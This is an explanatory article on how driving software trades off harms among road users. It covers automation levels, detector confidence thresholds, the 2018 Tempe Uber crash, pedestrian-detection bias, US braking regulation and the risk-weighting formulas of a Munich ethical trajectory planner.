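# How driving software trades off harms, and who can see or choose the trade-offs

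## Levels of automation and where moral choices enter

Driving software steers, accelerates or brakes a car on public roads, either alongside a human driver or in place of one. It ranges from automatic emergency braking, which acts for a second or two, to software that drives taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of the software now on the road falls in between, steering and controlling speed in a private car while the driver keeps watching. People commonly call these cars "semi-autonomous", while engineers call the software driver assistance.

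All of this software distributes risk among road users. If a car gives cyclists less room, its occupants arrive a little sooner but the cyclists are in more danger. If it brakes for every uncertain object ahead, it will rarely hit a pedestrian, but the drivers behind it will have to brake hard more often. Engineers make these trade-offs long before the drive, when they write the code, choose numerical settings or select the examples the software learns from.

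### Who must watch the road

Carmakers and regulators classify driving software on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the scale in 2014, and the current revision is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road, which is the human up to Level 2 and the software from Level 3. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "you drive, you monitor", even though a Level 2 system steers and brakes. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over on request, and at Levels 4 and 5 the human is a passenger.

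| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human; software warns or steps in for a moment | Human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Human, with continuous help on steering or speed | Human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Software does both | Human | GM's Super Cruise |
| 3 | Software | Software, with a human ready to take over | None on sale; a trial fleet of Arcfox cars in China |
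| 4 | Software, within set areas or conditions | Software | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Software, on every road in all conditions | Software | None |

Automatic emergency braking fits the scale badly. SAE International excludes it from "driving automation" because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, while the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports lists it under Level 0. Either way, it contains a trade-off, because somebody had to decide how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the software brakes.

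A level of automation applies to the feature that is running, not to the car, so the same car may drive at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the next village. The level also describes the human's intended role, whatever the human actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, even while neglecting that role.

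Level 2 is the mass-market level of automation. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had it, according to an official's figures in *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (People's Daily Online, 2026). GM's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but look away only briefly, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Tesla's system is also Level 2, despite its American name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German complaints that the name was misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

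Level 3 has almost disappeared from the market. According to the car website GreenCars, only Honda, BMW and Mercedes-Benz ever sold it, all in small numbers, and Honda gave up early. BMW's version, Personal Pilot, worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, February 2026) reported that BMW would drop Personal Pilot from the 7 Series that April and that Mercedes was shelving Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h. By December no carmaker appears to offer private buyers a new car with Level 3. S&P Global (2026), a market-research firm, attributes the failure to limited usefulness and regular deactivation, at a price that made customers expect more.

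BMW instead sells a Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h and costs €1,450 in the iX3, an electric SUV. That is more than twice the speed for about a quarter of the price, but the driver has to watch the road again.

China is still testing Level 3. Since January 2026 a fleet of Arcfox cars, made by the state-owned company BAIC, has driven set routes such as the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway, and by mid-October it had covered more than 150,000 km. TechInsights (2026), another research firm, describes these runs as tightly regulated trials, not commercial launches. BYD, a larger Chinese carmaker, had only just obtained a permit in December for tests at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

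American carmakers are aiming past Level 3. GM plans a system for 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on highways, but its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. Walford reports that Anderson thinks the numbered levels look like a continuous spectrum and hide a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that do not. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027, and only where the company already runs its own taxis (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

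Level 4 automation is available to the public mainly in driverless taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, noted another fully driverless service that had recently opened on the Las Vegas Strip.

A private buyer in late 2026 is therefore choosing among systems at Level 2 and below. NHTSA's chart lists the driver as "fully responsible" at these levels. Yet at Level 2 the software continuously sets the car's speed and lane position, using settings the manufacturer chose.

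### From the sensors to the steering wheel

Makers design each system for particular roads, weather and speeds, which engineers call its "operational design domain". Personal Pilot was designed for slow traffic on motorways. A narrow domain keeps the software away from situations it handles badly but also makes it less useful, which is a large part of why Level 3 sold so poorly.

Within those conditions, the software has to do some or all of the moment-to-moment work of driving. The standard, as given in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, divides that work into steering, speed control, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination. Engineers commonly build the software as a chain of five stages that runs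 many times a second.

Suppose that a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a truck approaches in the opposite lane.

The chain starts with sensing. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. GM's planned system uses all three, while other makers leave some out. Lidar is expensive, so choosing the sensors already means trading price against what the car can detect on a dark, wet road.

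Next, the software groups the raw measurements into separate objects, gives each a label such as "cyclist" or "truck", and estimates its position, size and speed. It usually attaches a degree of confidence to these labels and estimates. It may label a cyclist with a large box on the back as a cyclist at one moment and as an unknown object the next.

The software then predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. It may predict that a cyclist will probably ride straight on but may swerve around a drain cover, and that a truck will probably stay in its lane. If the software underestimates the chance of a swerve, the car will pass too close to the cyclist, even if every later step works perfectly.

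The part of the software called the planner then chooses the car's next path and speed by comparing several trajectories. Each trajectory is a possible path for the next few seconds, with a speed at each moment. One may pass the cyclist closely at full speed, another may swing wide, and a third may stay behind. Planners commonly score each trajectory with a formula, called the cost function, and choose the one with the lowest score. The formula contains weights, numbers that set how much one aim, such as a smooth ride, counts against another, such as distance from the cyclist.

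Control, the last stage, turns the chosen trajectory into movements of the steering, brakes and motor, and corrects for wind, slope and a slippery surface.

Some newer systems use an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to turn sensor input into a driving path without hand-written steps in between. Such a system still leaves a cyclist some amount of room, though engineers may never have specified how much.

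The standard requires only limited detection and response from a Level 2 system and leaves the rest to the driver. It does not count a brief lapse as a system failure if the lapse is caused by the inherent limits of the design. By this definition, a Level 2 car that momentarily overlooks the cyclist may be working as its makers intended, with the driver as the remaining safeguard.

### The cyclist and the truck

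To compare the trajectories, an engineer needs some measure of danger. Harm is the estimated injury to a person if a given collision happens. It depends on the speed of the impact, on the weight of whatever strikes the person, and on what protects them. Cyclists and pedestrians have no vehicle body around them, and engineers class them as vulnerable road users for that reason. Risk combines harm with likelihood:

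risk = probability of the collision × harm if it happens

Calculating risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity requires a scale that sets how much worse a death is than a broken wrist. Sensors cannot supply that scale, so someone has to choose it, and some choices make a likely bruise and an unlikely death equal risks. Two trajectories can also carry the same total risk but place it on different people. A planner that compares only the totals will treat them as equally good.

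On the two-lane road, if the car passes without moving over, the cyclist bears most of the risk, since a small swerve could cause a collision. If the car moves left, the cyclist is safer, but the gap to the truck shrinks. This shifts some of the risk to the car's occupants and, to a lesser degree, to the truck driver, who sits high up in a much heavier vehicle. The car can also wait behind the cyclist until the truck has gone by, which keeps the risk low for nearly everyone but delays the car's occupants and anyone queuing behind. A slower pass would do less harm in a collision, but it keeps the car beside the cyclist for longer.

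Usually the car and the truck pass and the cyclist is unharmed. Whoever chose the car's setting still made a moral choice, because it exposed the cyclist to danger so that someone else could arrive sooner. A human who passes too close does so on one road at a time, whereas a manufacturer's setting goes into every car that runs the same software. If the manufacturer reduces the gap slightly across a large fleet, more cyclists will probably get hurt over the years, though nobody may be able to tell which injuries the change caused.

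A supervising driver can only partly correct this. The driver can steer wider or brake, but must first notice that the software is about to leave too little room, and by then the car may already be level with the cyclist's back wheel.

### Seeing, changing and reconstructing

Three questions about such a setting are easy to confuse: whether the owner can see how the manufacturer set it, whether the owner can change it, and whether anyone can reconstruct after a crash what the software did and why.

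Being able to choose how a car trades off harms is separate from being able to see the trade-off. A button that switches from calm to brisk driving lets the owner change the car's behaviour without learning whether it affects only the distance to the car ahead or also the room left for cyclists. An owner who could read every line of the code might still be unable to change it. A recorder may show that the car passed very close to a cyclist but not whether the software had recognised the cyclist. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash with a similar gap in the evidence. Tesla's partly redacted data showed that driver assistance was on, which does not explain why the car left its side of the road.

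Unlike the owner, the cyclist and the truck driver never bought the car or agreed to its settings, and they may not know that software is steering it.

There are four ways to inspect how the manufacturer or the training process set a trade-off. The first is to read the code and its settings, which can reveal a hand-written weight directly but reveals much less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values. The second is to put the car, or a simulation of it, into staged encounters and measure how much room it leaves and when it brakes. The third is to read what the car recorded on a real drive, such as its speed, its steering and the objects the software recognised. The fourth is to ask the manufacturer, or the system itself, to explain what the car did, though the reasons given need checking because a plausible account can be wrong.

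## Braking for objects the car is unsure about

Automatic braking software usually has to act before it can reliably identify what is ahead. A dark shape at the roadside may be a pedestrian, a shadow or a bin bag. A neural network called the detector picks out possible objects from the sensor data and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software acts only on objects that score above it.

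Raising the threshold makes the car brake less often for things that are not there, but it also makes the software miss more real people. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* by running eight detectors on images of almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2 percent of the pedestrians when the researchers accepted every detection, and 10.8 percent when they accepted only those scoring 0.75 or more. The same change raised ALFNet's miss rate from 7 to 61 percent. A better detector makes the trade-off less severe, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

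### Where to put the threshold

The choice depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's way. Let L_miss be the loss if the car drives on and the person is there, and L_false the loss if it brakes and nobody is. Driving on then has an expected loss of p × L_miss, and braking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false. The car should brake when

p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

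which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, and the car should brake at a probability of about 0.1 percent. If a miss counts as 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. When a car brakes at a probability of exactly 0.1 percent, nothing is there 999 times out of 1,000. Its owner may well switch the feature off and lose its protection. An engineer who includes that risk in L_false will set a higher threshold.

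If the car fails to brake for a person ahead, that person may be hurt. Braking needlessly puts the occupants and the driver behind at risk, because that driver may run into them. The threshold for braking therefore involves a moral judgement, even if the engineers set it by trial and error on a test track.

The derivation assumes that braking prevents all of the harm, and that the car must either brake or carry on. In practice the software can slow gently first, which does little harm if the object turns out to be a shadow, so a lower probability is enough to justify it. A truck close behind raises L_false and with it the threshold. The rule also needs a true probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Of the objects that score 0.3, perhaps 30 percent are real, or perhaps 5 percent. Engineers have to check the scores against what was actually there, which is hardest for the very small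 probabilities at which this rule operates.

### The death in Tempe

The clearest public record of such a design is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

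The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
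| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

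The software detected an object in good time but mispredicted where it was going. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The p that matters for braking is therefore the probability that something will be in the way when the car arrives, which can stay near zero even when the sensors have a clear view of the object.

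When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it used the pause to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. At that speed, the car covers about 19 metres in a second. The operator heard no warning when the pause began.

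The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although police calculated that the car could have averaged 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the limit could still prevent the crash after the pause, the software would brake up to the limit. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. The car was still doing 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

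Uber had some reason to worry about traffic from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a needless stop, so the number is only weak support for suppressing the brakes. The design made sense only if the operator could be relied on to step in when the software failed to brake for a real hazard, and the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

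The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are optimistic.

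After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but Uber already knew what the software had to detect, and the result doesn't show how often the new version would brake unnecessarily.

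### Needless braking in cars on sale

Owners of ordinary cars have complained about the opposite error, unnecessary braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The regulator counted about 25,900 reports, roughly one for every 27 cars. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the complaint data matched the timing of Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

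NHTSA found no crashes and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. It reasoned that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Reports had also fallen after Tesla updated the software in early 2022, to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

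The complaints about Honda are fewer but more serious. They concern automatic emergency braking, whereas the Tesla investigation covered braking under cruise control and the features built on it. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints of needless emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords from model years 2017 to 2022. Across all its sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. It upgraded the investigation in April 2024. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

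NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes another investigation, which covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. Three of the reports allege a crash, according to *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a CarComplaints page. The page lists the case as pending, with no recall.

These cases give a rough idea of L_false. A brief, moderate slowdown seems to rarely cause a crash, at least while a driver can override it, but an emergency stop sometimes does. This favours software that slows early and gently on weak evidence and saves hard braking for strong evidence. The complaint figures are biased towards the owners of braking cars, who know whom to complain to. A driver who hits such a car from behind may never learn that software applied the brakes, and a pedestrian whom a car narrowly missed probably won't write to the manufacturer.

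### When the cameras cannot see

A low score can mean that the road is clear or that the detector cannot see it. In glare, fog or dust, software that treats every low score as a clear road will carry on at full speed. To avoid this, the software needs a separate estimate of how well its sensors are working.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which relies on cameras alone. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. The regulator identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. In other crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle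 ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that it has not seen every case, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

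The regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, up from 2.4 million. An engineering analysis can give the agency grounds to seek a recall, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) explains. The nine crashes show that the driver may get no useful warning when the system fails in glare, though nine crashes among millions of cars cannot show how often it fails.

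### Children, skin tone and people seen from the side

Even with one threshold for everybody, a detector may protect some people less than others. If it tends to give children lower scores, a child has to be closer or better lit than an adult before the car reacts.

There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even Cascade R-CNN, which missed only 5 percent of adults, missed 27 percent of children. At night, the detectors missed an average of 63 percent of children. The images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults, so the direction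 of the gap is more certain than its exact size.

Detectors struggle with small objects. Li and colleagues found that both the children and the people the detectors missed tended to take up small areas of the image. This would explain much of the detection gap between children and adults, but the gap is just as dangerous.

The evidence that detectors do worse on darker-skinned pedestrians is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Wilson and colleagues reported this pattern in 2019, using two general-purpose detectors and one American dataset, BDD100k. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same dataset and did not find it. On average, the detectors missed 29.7 percent of darker-skinned pedestrians and 30.2 percent of lighter-skinned ones. Three detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The test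 included only 789 darker-skinned pedestrians from a single dataset, so this failure to replicate the earlier result does not prove that detectors work equally well for everyone.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites Li's team for the claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, but the current version of the team's paper does not support it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a different result, a 2.8 percent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so this result is not directly comparable with a miss rate. Darker-skinned pedestrians may still be at a real disadvantage in the dark.

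In tests by Li and colleagues, the detectors missed about 17 percent of both women and men by day. At night, they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were also more likely to miss people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or had their legs together. Missing people seen from the side is the most worrying, since they are often crossing the road. Hiding the lower body, as a parked car might, hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so engineers would not have to trade accuracy against fairness in this case.

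These studies tested research detectors on single camera images, not production cars, which track objects over time and may also have radar or lidar. Bias can also enter after detection, when the software decides whether to stop. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on whether to give way to a pedestrian, a decision in which human drivers show racial and gender bias. According to its title, the models can inherit that bias, so a car might detect all pedestrians equally well but stop less often for some of them.

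### The American rule on emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that would limit how often carmakers may let a car fail to brake for a vehicle or pedestrian. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements for new cars and light trucks. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. The agency expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

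These requirements specify test-track results but no confidence threshold. A manufacturer can meet them with better sensors or, more cheaply, by making the car brake on weaker evidence, which would cause more needless stops. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that the standard would "endlessly" frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the industry's petitions but left the standard largely intact (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The trade group sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

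On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic emergency braking, so the delay concerns how well it must work. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called it "an unnecessary delay".

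NHTSA is also asking carmakers and the public for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Good data would help estimate L_false, which has so far been based largely on complaints. The comment period lasts 60 days from the proposal's official publication. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposed change.

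## Cost functions that divide risk among road users

A braking threshold determines when a car reacts to one possible obstacle. When several people are nearby, the planner also has to divide the risk among them, because steering away from one person often means steering towards another. Engineers can leave this division implicit, for instance by fixing a minimum distance that the car keeps from everybody, or they can write it into the cost function.

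A team at the Technical University of Munich wrote the division of risk among road users into a planner's cost function. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) sets out the formulas, and the team released the code, so anyone can check how the planner weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. The project grew out of the debate about cars that must choose whom to hit. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out that a real car can't predict with certainty who will die, and that it can choose among countless paths, not just two. The team wanted a method for all driving, not only for the last second before a crash.

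### From many trajectories to one

The planner works in four steps. It starts by generating many trajectories and estimating the risk each one creates for every nearby road user.

The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory drops to a lower level if the car could not physically follow it, if it leads to a collision, or if its risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The planner scores the trajectories in the highest level that contains any, follows the one with the lowest score for one time step, and starts again.

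For valid trajectories, the score has three parts:

total cost = risk cost + mobility cost + comfort cost

The mobility cost rises when the car makes slow progress, and the comfort cost rises with hard acceleration and jolts. If no valid trajectory remains, the planner scores trajectories on risk alone. It therefore weighs a passenger's lost time against the cyclist's safety in ordinary driving but not in an emergency.

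### Estimating each person's risk

A neural network predicts where each road user will be over the next two seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each prediction is a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread of less likely ones around it. The planner calculates how much of that spread falls inside the space the car will occupy at that moment, and uses the result as the probability of a collision, p. The calculation doesn't account for detection errors, so a pedestrian the detector misses adds no risk to any trajectory.

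Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root gives the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction in front of it divides the shock according to mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94 percent of the approach speed and the car's by 6 percent. If the same car meets a 15-tonne truck head-on, the car takes 91 percent.

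The planner then converts the change in speed into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

In practice, H is the estimated probability of at least a "serious" injury, grade three on a medical scale that runs to six. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted c₀, c₁ and c_area to American crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and a higher one for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

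Multiplying p by H gives the risk at each moment, and the planner keeps only the highest value:

R = maximum over time of (p × H)

The team did not add up the chances of a collision at each moment because the chances of hitting the same person at one moment and the next are not independent. Awkwardly, a car that drives beside a cyclist for two seconds therefore gets the same R as one that passes in half a second, if their worst moments are equally dangerous.

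### A limit on risk

A car that accepted no risk would never move. The maximum acceptable risk is an explicit limit on how much risk the car may accept. Geisslinger and colleagues compare it to a speed limit, with which a government also accepts some danger to keep traffic flowing, but without quantifying that danger.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation on the same planner, Geisslinger (2024) demonstrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, facing a stream of oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the planner chose to overtake, because the mobility cost grew as the car fell below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no programmed rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, and one second instead of two can be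 too short to detect the danger.

A stricter risk limit can result in a higher average risk. Geisslinger tried several limits in 2,000 simulated scenes, using a planner whose cost function had no risk term. Without a limit, the average risk was 10.8 in 100,000. A limit of one in 10,000 cut it to 7.1, but a limit of one in a million gave 8.6. This is probably because the planner often finds no trajectory that meets a very strict limit, and in those cases the limit doesn't rule out any of them.

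It is also hard to tell whether a given limit is strict without knowing how often cars come close to it. The limit applies to each plan, which covers about two seconds. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so a car that drove constantly at a limit of one in ten million would have roughly a one in 5,600 chance of seriously injuring somebody each hour. Real risk stays near zero most of the time, though.

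### Four principles and their formulas

The risk cost combines four terms. For n road users with risks R₁ to R_n, it is

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

where w_B, w_E and w_M are the weights for total risk, equality and the worst-off. The last term, for responsibility, has no weight of its own.

The total-risk term is the average risk:

J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n

Minimising total risk expresses the utilitarian idea that a benefit to one person can outweigh a loss to another. Used alone, it can put all the risk on one person. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it favours a 50 percent chance of the maximum harm of 1 to one person over a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people, because the total risk is 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

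The equality term is the average difference between two people's risks:

J_E = sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs / number of pairs

The equality term penalizes differences in risk between road users, on the principle that nobody should bear much more risk than anyone else. Software that minimized only this term would choose the certain death of two people over a small chance of a slight injury to one of them, because their risks are equal in the first case and unequal in the second.

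The worst-off term takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability:

J_M = (largest H)^γ

This is the maximin rule, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. The philosopher Derek Leben had earlier applied it to cars by comparing each person's chance of survival, which takes probability into account. The Munich version leaves probability out, so a planner that used only this term would accept a near-certain harm of 0.8 to avoid a one-in-a-million harm of 0.9.

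The exponent γ is meant to shrink the worst-off term, which would otherwise far outweigh the others, because typical risks in the simulations are a few in 100,000 while a harm can easily be 0.5. Bringing 0.5 down to about one in 100,000 takes an exponent of about 17. But then a harm of 0.9 counts more than 20,000 times as much as a harm of 0.5. Whoever chooses γ therefore also chooses a moral weight, even if the aim is only to put the terms on one scale.

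The responsibility term reduces the weight of people who cause the danger:

J_R = r₁ × R₁ + … + r_n × R_n

Each r lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches 1, so nobody's risk is ignored completely. The planner assigns r by working out which areas each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r because of the mass of their vehicles, and a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead gets one too. The moral justification is that people who create a risk have a weaker claim to protection from it. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

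The division by n in the last term comes from the dissertation and is missing from the formula in the 2022 paper. Without it, when there are three road users, any r above one third would make that person's part of the total-risk cost negative, and the planner would be rewarded for putting them in more danger. Geisslinger describes this hazard and adds the division to prevent it.

### Passing close or passing wide

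Suppose that the planner has estimated the following risks for the cyclist and the truck, in arbitrary units.

| | Occupant | Cyclist | Truck driver | Mean risk | Mean pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

If the car passes close, the three differences are 5, 1 and 6, which average 4. If it passes wide, they are 3, 4 and 1, which average 2.67. The total-risk term therefore favours passing close, and the equality term favours passing wide. Leaving the other terms aside, the car passes wide when

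w_B × 2.67 + w_E × 2.67 < w_B × 2.33 + w_E × 4

which simplifies to w_E > w_B / 4. The cyclist gets more room only if the equality weight exceeds a quarter of the total-risk weight. A selfish planner, which counts only the occupant's risk, compares 1 with 5 and passes close.

Two defensible sets of weights lead the car to pass the cyclist at different distances. With the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used for their demonstration, the car passes wide. Geisslinger later derived weights from an online survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. The equality weight is then 23 percent of the total-risk weight, just under a quarter, so the car passes close.

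The worst-off term could favour either passing close or swinging wide, because it depends on harms, which the table does not include. If the worst outcome would be a head-on crash with the truck, and that could happen only when the car swings wide, the term would favour passing close, however unlikely the crash is.

The result also depends on who else is in view. If there is also a pedestrian on the far pavement whose risk is zero either way, the mean risks become 1.75 and 2, and the mean differences 3.17 and 2.67. The equality weight now has to exceed half the total-risk weight before the car gives the cyclist more room. With five such bystanders, the equality term itself favours passing close, because the gaps between the endangered people and the safe ones outweigh the gap between occupant and cyclist. The team divided by the number of pairs to keep the term on the same scale in a crowd,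 which it does, but bystanders can still change the car's choice.

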